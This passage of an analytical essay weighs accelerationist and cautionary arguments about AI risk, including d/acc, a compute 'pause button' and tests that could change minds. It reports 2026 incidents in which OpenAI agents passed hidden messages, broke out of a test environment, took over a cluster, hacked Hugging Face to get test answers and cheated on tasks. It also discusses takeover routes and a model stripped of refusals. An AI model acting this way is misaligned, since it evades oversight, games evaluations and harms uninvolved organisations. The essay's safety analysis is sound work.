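If humanity lasted another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would be born. If each of them counted as much as a living person, a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile provided it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 1.6 million. On these figures, future people would lose very little from a delay and everything from extinction, although techno-optimists often say that delay mostly harms people who are not yet born.

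Jones was surprised to find that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk, as one would expect, from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with *γ* at 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. In a simpler example without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan also doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to achieve it.

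But this example assumes that people who refuse AI will never live longer by other means. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans in 200 years anyway, AI only brings the benefit forward by 200 years out of a million, and the acceptable risk falls from 50 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore hardly ever take a large risk to speed up something that would probably arrive later anyway.

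That reasoning can demand too much of people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that giving future people full weight would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation to reduce the risk of extinction, and they conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes, because of the benefits to the people who would pay for it.

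## Steering technology towards defence and safety

Shulman and Thornley advise governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but governments must then decide what to fund. Several writers who still believe in progress but accept much of the case for caution want them to fund technologies that protect people, and to try to finish these before the dangerous ones arrive. If these writers are right, premise 6 (restraint lowers the risk at an acceptable cost) matters less, because much of the protection would come from building protective technologies.

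### The order in which inventions arrive

Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002. He suspects that if people keep doing science, they will eventually make nearly every important possible invention. If so, a permanent ban on a dangerous invention would probably fail, but people might still change which inventions come first. In a 2019 definition quoted in Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Bostrom advises slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

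Suppose a kit for making deadly germs will appear in 10 years and a vaccine system that can stop them will appear in 15, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between.

| What changes | Years of exposure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10% |
| Both arrive in half the time | 2.5 | 5% |
| Only the germ kit arrives in half the time | 10 | 18% |
| The vaccine system arrives four years sooner | 1 | 2% |
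| The germ kit arrives four years later | 1 | 2% |

Speeding up technology in general helps in this example only if it speeds up the defence too. Hurrying the defence and delaying the weapon, shown in the last two rows, are equally safe, but market liberals prefer to hurry the defence because anyone can build a vaccine system without stopping anybody else from doing anything.

### Buterin's d/acc

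In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin turned the idea into a programme that a techno-optimist could join. He thinks that delaying technology in general by even ten years would do enormous harm. But he puts AI in a small class of events that includes humans overtaking monkeys, and he doesn't trust the profit motive to choose the right inventions. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on a treaty to save it.

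The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin divides defence into four kinds.

| Kind of defence | What it protects against | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Filters that clean indoor air |
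| Cyber | Hackers and fraudsters | Cryptography that lets people prove their citizenship without giving their names |
| Information | Falsehoods, where people disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users with opposing politics approve them |

He also has a political reason for favouring defence. Switzerland gives great power to its provinces and voters, and he thinks it has survived partly because mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, frightened people look for a strong protector, who may never give up power. Good air filters would give governments less reason to order people to stay at home. Such defences would avoid much of the surveillance that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world might need.

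Buterin calls d/acc a more selective form of e/acc. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that e/acc, even if decentralised, offers no good way to handle a world where attack is easier than defence, or AIs becoming more powerful than people. He also rejects a general slowdown, because delay has serious downsides and whoever cheats gets ahead. D/acc gives developers something to build, whereas he thinks the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop.

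He doesn't oppose every delay, however. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group, such as a company or a government. A majority chose the delay in all nine. His followers don't represent the general public, but the result suggests that people who dislike central control may accept a delay if it applies to everyone.

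### An emergency brake on computing power

Critics from the AI safety movement told Buterin that d/acc might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that it could be only about six years away. He found this the most compelling objection to his first essay. In the sequel, he recommends liability first. If that proves too weak, he says governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

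Buterin describes a possible way to shut down industrial AI chips. Manufacturers would put a secure component into every such chip, but not into consumer laptops. The chips would need digital signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and would stop if any of the three refused to sign. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its army. This matters to Buterin because he thinks a military is the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and safety laws usually exempt the military.

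The brake would do little harm while unused, but it would let any one of the three bodies halt frontier AI everywhere. That ought to worry anyone who shares Caplan's fear of world government, although the bodies could only stop chips, not direct them. The brake would also work only on chips that contain the component, so governments would have to agree on it years before the emergency.

How much time the brake would gain depends on how quickly software improves. If better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, they would offset a 90 per cent cut in available computing power in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. Buterin calls the brake a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do today's supercomputer work within about five years.

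In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. According to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin replied that it would be better to build the "pause button" than to slow AI down now. In an exchange reported by Coinlive, a critic called Buterin's proposal naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed it would be hard, but thought it easier than other kinds of pause because the hardware would enforce it and countries would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began.

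### How factories became safer

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues in a series of essays that safety is one of the things progress produces. In his account, nature is dangerous, and technology removes many of its dangers but adds new ones that people then have to work on too. On this view, making a machine safer improves it as surely as making it faster. One of his examples is the American factory.

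The investigator Crystal Eastman counted 526 deaths from work accidents in the Pittsburgh area in one year, 1906–07. An injured worker who wanted compensation generally had to sue and prove that the employer had been careless. The worker could still lose if a colleague had caused the accident, if he had been slightly careless himself, or if the court decided that he had accepted the risk by taking the job. Employers therefore paid for few of the injuries in their factories.

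Starting in 1911, most U.S. states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay a fixed amount for an injury regardless of who was at fault. Employers bought insurance, and insurers sent inspectors and charged safer factories less. Engineers covered gears and belts with guards and redesigned machines to keep workers' hands out of them. Most of these devices were simple, and the laws gave companies a reason to buy them. But the laws were not the only reason factories became safer, since U.S. Steel had started its own safety campaign several years earlier.

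Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from engineering, insurance or law, but later research gives some idea of the law's effect. The economists James Chelius and Price Fishback studied states that adopted the new rules. Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell, while Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Factory owners could put guards on machines, but miners often worked far from any supervisor and were paid by the ton, so they may have taken more risks once they had better accident compensation. Making someone pay for accidents works best when that person controls the danger.

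This history is good evidence that safety and growth can go together. It is weaker evidence that people will make superintelligence safe in time, because the reforms followed thousands of deaths, and insurers and engineers learned from those accidents what to fix. Crawford wants people to anticipate more dangers as technology gets more powerful, which requires them to act before they have such accidents to learn from.

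### Nielsen's plan for dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a book on neural networks, came to doubt whether he should work on science and technology at all. He feared what he calls a recipe for ruin, a set of instructions so cheap and simple that a few ordinary people could use it to cause a catastrophe. No one knows of such a recipe today, but he expects people to discover one eventually and thinks a superintelligence would speed up the discovery. He thinks some recipes may be "dominant", meaning almost no defence would work against them.

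Nielsen therefore argues that alignment alone would not make AI safe, since people could still misuse an obedient system. He describes an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt's research group asked people to use a language model to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. A version with its restrictions removed gave some participants nearly all the key information, though they could probably have found it elsewhere with more effort.

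Nielsen still wants to be an optimist, but he compares accelerationists who deny the risk to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. He proposes "coceleration", which lets AI's capabilities advance as long as safety keeps up. He thinks companies will provide the safety that customers notice. After three crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, buyers abandoned the model and rival manufacturers learned to build safer jets. Markets do worse with damage that is slow, hidden or spread over millions of people, so other institutions have to address it.

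Nielsen's best example of such an institution is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Members of an international consortium, who make about 80 per cent of the world's supply, voluntarily check each order against a database of dangerous pathogens. This screening is quite easy to evade, and it misses companies outside the consortium. A prototype called SecureDNA checks orders in encrypted form, so the screeners never learn what a customer is making. Nielsen also discusses keeping encrypted records that investigators could search only with something like a warrant, for instance after a suspicious outbreak. He calls surveillance "an idea of last resort", and looks for forms of it that would stop a catastrophe without giving anyone the powers of a secret police.

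In 2024 Nielsen advised people not to work for companies building human-level AI unless those companies were making major sacrifices for unprofitable kinds of safety. He doubted that any leading company was doing so. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is a small sacrifice of this kind.

### Slowing down in order to go faster

Some people who expect and want rapid progress now support pacing it. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) predicts enormous technological progress in a very short time and argues for slowing slightly so that an already fragile society can adapt. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) offers the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". It adapts a saying from military training, where a soldier who rushes to reload is likely to fumble and lose more time than he saved.

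Whether the saying holds for AI depends on how much delay a mistake would cause. Suppose hurried development has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, after which governments would ban frontier AI for five years. The expected delay is six months. If slowing development by two months halved the chance of an accident, it would save three months on average, so AI would arrive a month sooner. If it cut the chance only to 8 per cent, it would save little more than one month, so AI would arrive later. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a warning for accelerationists, because it caused no proven deaths but still badly damaged the industry Andreessen wishes had grown.

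Fist and Khan, of the pro-growth Institute for Progress, share this fear of a panicked response. In an August 2026 analysis, they cite the proposed ban on AI data centres as the kind of policy that frightened politicians may choose, since it would block useful work along with the dangerous kind. They consider three dangers from AI that does AI research:

- models may learn to design weapons faster than anyone can prepare defences;
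- companies may lose control of models that improve faster than the systems for monitoring them;
- one company may keep a model far better than anything the public can use.

They do not ask for a slowdown now. If one becomes necessary, they want the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and encourage companies to move people and computers to other work. Some would help spread useful AI through the economy, and the rest would work on safer models, cyber-defence and biological defence. Innovation as a whole need not slow down. Amodei's proposed waiting period is fairly similar, because it would restrict the use of a new model to improve later models.

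The plan is attractive to a techno-optimist, but it requires regulators to find the right threshold, and Fist and Khan leave open which activities it should cover. It is easier to switch chips from training models to designing drugs than to switch researchers. Fist and Khan also want the United States to extend its lead in AI so that it has more time to deal with the risks. One reader objected that this seems to require research they might want to slow. Extending the lead through export controls instead of faster research would avoid that problem.

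### Telling defence from offence

All these plans assume that people can tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Researchers who wanted to prevent pandemics planned to publish a list of animal viruses ranked by how dangerous they might be to people. The list would help both vaccine makers and anyone choosing a virus to use as a weapon. The FBI concluded that a scientist in the US army's biodefence programme posted the anthrax letters that were sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001 and killed five people.

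Buterin replies that the distinction is still useful despite difficult cases, just as people value freedom while disagreeing about what counts as freedom. He is also sceptical about military technology, because a weapon built to defend one country may be used to attack another a few years later. His programme is most convincing for things that would hardly help an attacker, such as air filters and local food supplies, and least convincing for alignment research, which makes AI safer but also makes it a better product, and so may speed up the race.

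Progress in defence could do harm if it stopped halfway. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two countries that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The countries do best when defence is much easier than attack, since a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. But as attack gets easier, their welfare first falls and then rises again. If attack starts out very easy, a modest improvement in defence could therefore leave them worse off. The model is about rival states, so it offers little evidence about an AI that attacks everyone, but it is a reason not to assume that every step towards defence helps.

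### When the attacker is smarter than the defenders

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world and a defence against each. Cyber-defence would stop it from hacking computers, biological defence would stop it from spreading a plague, and information defence would stop it from persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Some of these defences work without outthinking the attacker. An air filter catches a virus no matter how clever the virus's designer was. A mathematical proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw holds against any hacker, if the proof covers everything that matters and the hardware works as expected.

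Cyber defenders may also get to use the strongest AI first. Fist and Khan point out that defenders can use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it, and that the US government has a 30-day early-access programme. A hospital that takes 60 days to install a fix would still be exposed for a month. Early access also does not help against a model that attacks before its release. In July, OpenAI's agents found ways to exchange hundreds of thousands of messages during training and testing. They shared methods of breaking out, took over one of the company's computing clusters, and then attacked organisations that had no warning.

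Biological defence is harder, because nobody can remotely repair eight billion human bodies. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, clean air slows the virus, and 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects it and stay at home if infected. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others, clean air prevents 60 per cent of infections, and the precautions prevent 30 per cent of the rest. Each patient then infects 0.84 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If an AI designed a virus that would normally infect eight others per patient, the same defences would reduce that only to about 2.2, and the virus would keep spreading. Noah Smith, who published the Institute for Progress analysis in his newsletter, thinks there is a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within 10 or 20 years.

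Information defence looks weakest. In his first essay, Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and he thinks they could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. If a superintelligence could manipulate adults as easily, it might fool the users on both sides of a political divide whose judgement Community Notes depends on.

Buterin doesn't claim that people with ordinary tools could hold out indefinitely. He also doubts that rival AIs would stay in balance. Ethereum's developers had to work to cut the share of its network running one popular program from over 70 per cent to under 45, and no similar effort could restore the balance once AIs were stronger than people. He hopes people will eventually join their minds to the machines through brain implants, and perhaps by copying their minds onto computers. Nielsen objects that enhanced people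 could also misuse their new power, and that the companies making the implants might gain control over people's thoughts. Buterin therefore makes a good case for d/acc as preparation against moderately capable attackers, but his plan for a hostile superintelligence is much more speculative.

### Paying for defences that earn no profit

Some defences sell well because they protect the buyer, as when a bank buys better security to keep its own money safe. Others mostly benefit people other than the buyer. Suppose an air filter costs a restaurant $5,000, saves it $2,000 in sick leave, and prevents $20,000 of illness among people its customers would have infected. The filter is worth far more to the city than it costs, but the restaurant won't buy it because it would lose $3,000.

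Buterin admits that public funding has often been an excuse for central planning and that it favours insiders. He helped develop quadratic funding, which pays each project the square of the sum of the square roots of the donations to it. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but a single $100 donation brings it only $100. A matching fund pays the difference, so ordinary donors decide where most of the money goes. In practice, the money goes to well-known projects, and obscure but essential software gets nothing. In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors compare a few pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands more.

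These schemes are mainly ways to divide money that someone has already provided. Balvi, a fund that supports much of the biological work Buterin praises, exists because of an accidental windfall in 2021 from the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Protection against extinction needs a more dependable source of money. Buterin would also make the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI hijacked their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to pay for security in advance.

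The rescue of the ozone layer shows how a law can create a market for a safer product. Manufacturers had put CFCs into refrigerators because the ammonia used before sometimes leaked and killed people, and scientists learned only decades later that CFCs destroyed ozone. Du Pont, the largest producer, hesitated but eventually supported the worldwide switch away from CFCs. Nielsen recounts that it had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier, so it was well placed to sell them. A rule that only well-secured data centres may run frontier models could similarly create a market for better computer security. Many libertarians would resist such a government restriction, but Buterin says that d/acc accepts some intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later.

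## What would change their minds, and what already has

Buterin would accept drastic intervention if the danger were great enough, and Ball has named a case in which he would support banning AI development altogether. These commitments matter only if people can recognize the danger early enough to act.

### What a useful condition looks like

Someone who says what would change their mind has to pick an event that people could observe. It should be likely to happen before a disaster, since nobody can revise a view after extinction. It also must not be something that would happen whether the technology is dangerous or safe, because then it wouldn't help anyone tell which it is.

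Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount by which an event should move someone. Let *p* be the chance a person gives to the danger beforehand, *a* the chance of the event if the danger is real, and *b* the chance of the event if it isn't. After the event, the person's new estimate of the danger should be

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table uses made-up values of *a* and *b* for a person who starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI will try to take control from people.

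| Event | Chance if the danger is real (*a*) | Chance if it isn't (*b*) | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models get higher test scores | 95% | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| A model hides its plans from its operators | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| An AI masters nanotechnology overnight | 10% | 0.1% | 84% | 4.5% |

Higher test scores are almost useless as evidence, because everyone expects them. An AI that developed nanotechnology overnight would convince almost anybody, but a sceptic can learn very little from the fact that this hasn't happened, since on these figures most dangerous AIs wouldn't manage it either. Searching AIs for hidden plans would provide much better evidence, because either finding them or failing to find them should change people's views.

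### The conditions on offer

Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could design a strand of genetic material that would start a chain of ever more capable molecular machines, and then use those machines to take over the world. Dean Ball writes that he would support a ban too if he agreed that an AI might get from today's knowledge to finished nanotechnology "in what amounts to an instant" (bottom row of the table).

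Ball would only have to believe that this might happen. That makes the condition better than it looks, because a ban that began after it happened would be too late. But he doesn't say what lesser sign would convince him. An AI that needed three years and a thousand automated laboratories would not meet his condition, though many people would want to stop it well before the three years were up. A commenter on the essay suggested a condition that is easier to check, which is that Ball should name the economically important tasks he thinks AI will never be able to do, and change his mind if it does them.

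Ball also has an argument from incentives, which is harder to test. After leaving the White House, he told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligence was at least 80 per cent likely within 20 years, but that the risk of a model going rogue was low, though not zero. He said that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses. War is costly and destroys wealth, so a clever AI that wanted power would probably get it by creating economic value. He conceded that a world with such an AI would be very hard to distinguish from one in which developers had solved alignment. If so, years of profitable and well-behaved AI would be weak evidence that the systems shared human aims.

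In October 2026 Ball gave another condition, which is easier to monitor. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a lecture audience that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competition, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". By then he was working for OpenAI, having announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would lead a new policy team there from 6 July.

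Sales figures would probably show this early enough for people to react. If such companies had 0.1 per cent of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would have about 6 per cent after six years and half after nine. People who noticed at 6 per cent would have three years to react before the share reached half. If the share doubled every month, people would have three months. It is unclear which tenets Ball would have to give up, so his condition is a better guide to when he would reconsider than to what he would then support.

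Cowen has asked for a movement in market prices and for a model. Prices would not move in time to warn of a sudden takeover. On Russ Roberts's podcast in 2023, he complained that people who worry about climate change or a pandemic can point to models that others test against data, while about twenty years of discussion of AI risk had not produced one. Economists including Jones, Growiec and Prettner have since built several, but these take the probability of catastrophe as an input and calculate how much risk to accept. Nobody has a tested model that estimates the probability, so Cowen's request for a model is half met at best. That request may also be unreasonable, because epidemiologists had earlier epidemics to learn from and there has been no comparable AI catastrophe to study.

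In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen rightly asks what would falsify the fear of AI, and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. His own argument does badly on these questions. He says that AI can't want anything because it is not alive, and nothing an AI did could count against that. For example, an agent that stole money and copied itself to avoid deletion would still not be alive. His claim that people will always be the masters of technology is testable, but only the disaster it rules out could disprove it.

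Buterin would try liability first, then cut the world's computing power if liability proved too weak. No government has imposed the kind of liability he wants, so nobody can find out whether it is too weak. Even if one did, the first clear sign that it was too weak could be a very bad accident.

The arguments of Hanson, Pinker and Crawford also imply tests, though the three might not accept them. Hanson expects no single project to outrun the rest of the world, so a leader whose advantage kept growing would count against him. Near misses would not, because he predicted many for every catastrophe. Pinker thinks a machine won't have a drive for power unless engineers give it one. He should worry if systems kept acquiring money and control that their tasks did not require. Crawford treats safety as a product of progress, and a failure that kept recurring long after engineers had studied it would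 weaken that view.

Some of the forecasts that are easiest to check come from a November debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Within about a year, it will be clear which of them was closer on timing, but that won't settle whether AI systems will turn against people.

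### The attack on Hugging Face

Much of the argument in 2026 was about an OpenAI test that went wrong. In July the company was measuring how well some of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work for the test, according to a company statement reprinted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were trying to get the answers to the test, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts. OpenAI did not notice for several days.

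Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, one database, internal passwords and keys, and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it distributed.

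Yudkowsky and his allies see the attack as one of a series of incidents. In an anniversary post for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. They say that successive swarms cooperated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They add that the company's first announcements made the events seem much less serious than later investigations found them to be.

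Others blamed the way OpenAI had set up the test. Dubach stresses that tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring all shaped what the agents did, and one of his headings is "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* likewise calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. It criticises Dwarkesh Patel's widely discussed account for describing agents as "giddy with excitement", and asks for something closer to an air-crash report.

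That is fair criticism of the style, but an air-crash report would still have to explain why agents that were supposed to pass a test attacked a company. Weak barriers explain how they got out. The reduced refusals help explain why they were willing to hack, but OpenAI had not asked them to hack anyone outside the test. Better barriers might well have stopped them, so the systems reading is reassuring as long as engineers can build barriers the next model can't get through.

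Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, collected three more dismissive reactions from readers. Some said the attack was a marketing stunt, though losing control of its models and breaking into a partner's systems would be a strange way for a company to advertise itself. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. Platformer replies that the victim of a break-in doesn't much care whether the intruder is sentient or where it got the idea. If science fiction in the training data can lead a model to behave like this, that is a reason to worry more. These are good answers to the claim that the incident was trivial, but even a serious hack is far less severe than human extinction.

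People who favour open competition could take a different lesson from the same events. Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had allowed their release only with limits on their hacking skills. The company used Chinese open models instead. A rule meant to make AI safer had deprived a victim of the best tools, which is the kind of harm that critics of premise 6 (restraint lowers the risk at an acceptable cost) predict. Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open defensive tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort, and points out that an open model with the strongest hacking skills might help attackers more than defenders.

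How far the attack should change someone's mind depends largely on how likely they thought it was even if the danger was not real. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that the attack had an 80 per cent chance of happening if it is. If the attack had only a 10 per cent chance of happening otherwise, their estimate should rise to about 30 per cent. If careless testing made that chance 60 per cent, their estimate should rise to less than 7 per cent. So the two sides disagree partly about how careless they expected AI companies to be, and anyone who did not write that expectation down beforehand can easily adjust it afterwards.

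OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, described a "critical" model as one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If the company developed such a model, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer thought the attack seemed to fit the description and asked OpenAI whether it did, but got no answer. OpenAI told Fortune that it was conducting a "thorough review". OpenAI's condition for halting was much better than most conditions critics of caution have offered, because it named an event that people could observe before any catastrophe, but OpenAI itself had to decide whether to stop.

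### People who changed their minds about timing

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and economists on a podcast, had been fairly sceptical of short timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

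Patel's main reason is progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a famous problem without being able to do either. He thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mostly want better models, which they often get by persistently trying combinations of existing ideas. A researcher friend has told him that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

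He also has some direct evidence from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's use of AI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that people are wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. A reader who uses AI every day had objected that he saw nothing of the kind. Both Patel and the reader could be right if AI research is unusually easy to automate. Patel's new view is a strong challenge to anyone who denies premise 1 (people are likely to build far more capable AI), but it has little bearing on what goals such an AI would have.

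Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, changed his mind in September, using a test that other people could apply. He imagined sending the previous few weeks' news back twenty years, and asked whether his younger self would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything. He answered yes, with "no backsies", and concluded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, reposted the passage there without comment in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026). The repost is not evidence that either of them agrees with Aaronson.

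The test makes it harder for people to change their standards after seeing the evidence. Ball ran almost the same test in his October lecture and got the opposite result. He said that if people who expected AI to displace workers rapidly had heard five or ten years ago what it can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Both can be right, because Aaronson was testing how capable AI would become and Ball was testing how quickly those capabilities would change society. Ball's result is decent support for his view that powerful technology spreads slowly. It is less reassuring about an AI takeover, which could happen before most people had lost their jobs.

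### People who changed their minds about danger or policy

The programmer Fernando Borretti went from excitement about AI to alarm. He explained why, topic by topic, in *The Education of a Doomer*, published on 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned. He had been an optimist partly out of boredom. Born in 1994, he grew up reading about molecular manufacturing and interstellar travel, while the real future seemed to offer thinner screens and cheaper solar panels. AI was the first thing that made the future he had read about feel close.

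He had also expected that there would always be something for him to do, because people have automated 99 per cent of the jobs of 1790 and become richer. He now fears, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that people could lose their power once the economy and the state no longer need their work.

Borretti had hoped alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem. Early language models seemed very human, could explain morality well and failed only in small ways. He says that since about 2024 developers have relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. In his view, this has made models more capable, harder to understand and more misaligned, much as Yudkowsky predicted. He had also assumed that people would want to stay in control. Watching them let chatbots write their papers, code and arguments persuaded him that many will hand over power willingly, because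 they will think the machines do a better job.

His point about reinforcement learning is the strongest of these, because it concerns a change in how companies build AI and the incidents of 2026 fit it. The point about chatbots is much weaker, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore it the next day, and submitting an essay written by AI is very different from giving AI control of an army.

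Noah Smith has also become more worried, but for a different reason. In 2023 he argued that language models were not going to destroy humanity, but he now fears a plague designed with AI. He mainly fears misuse, so better alignment alone would not reassure him. By September he was arguing that sceptics, and China, needed to be made "properly scared".

However, fear can spread for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings did not catch on, but that the events of the summer had made people more receptive by the time Coxon resigned. Lambert notes that some of the most extreme views reached the public, and thinks fear appeals to people because it is the simplest story. A written account such as Borretti's or Patel's is therefore more useful than a count of newly frightened people,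 because readers can check the reasons.

Ball changed his position on policy first. On 4 May he and Ben Buchanan published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026) in The New York Times, arguing that AI had become powerful enough to pose immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked urgency. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and compulsory safety audits of frontier models. An audit requirement is a large concession from Ball, and many of his e/acc allies took the article as a betrayal.

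Ball's views changed less than they thought. He seems to have changed his mind mainly about how soon the government needed to act. He had already told Wiblin that misuse was a real danger and that holding a terrorist liable for a pandemic was no answer, joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He also thought AI companies had to do something about harms that people had discussed for years.

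Ball's view of rogue AI changed in August. He had told Wiblin that the idea of a model turning on people "just doesn't sound right", and that the technology did not seem to be heading that way. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that in the Hugging Face incident, agents went beyond their tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways nobody had authorised. He says people are right to worry about what an "untethered" superintelligence might mean for their institutions and lives, and that it is a mistake to pretend decentralisation solves every problem. He still thinks concentrated power is the largest risk, and he wants any collective action to be "as narrow and modest as possible".

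The post gives his personal views, but he wrote it as an OpenAI employee, about an attack that began three days after he started there. OpenAI had reasons both to appear contrite and to play down its failure, so it is hard to know how the job would have influenced what he wrote. The May article is better evidence of his views because he wrote it before he joined. In October he went further and predicted that such incidents would get worse in "severity, scale, and speed", and that governments would make much of AI policy "in a state of crisis".

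### Those who stayed put or grew less worried

Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and later co-founded several Silicon Valley companies. Asked how dangerous AI is in an October interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called the public debate a "clown show" and the fear of extinction "complete and absolute nonsense". He takes some risks seriously, especially in cybersecurity and product liability, and is more concerned about agents than about chatbots. But he rejects a story in which machines come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. Premise 3 (it may not share human aims) does not depend on that story, so a person could agree with everything Kaplan says about living machines and still be worried.

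Erdil saw the same mathematics results as Patel but kept much longer timelines. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. They agreed that this is not a huge difference, that society needs a workable plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. They still disagreed about how much comfort to take from how nice current AIs mostly seem. Erdil rejects the most urgent forecasts but accepts a good part of the case for caution.

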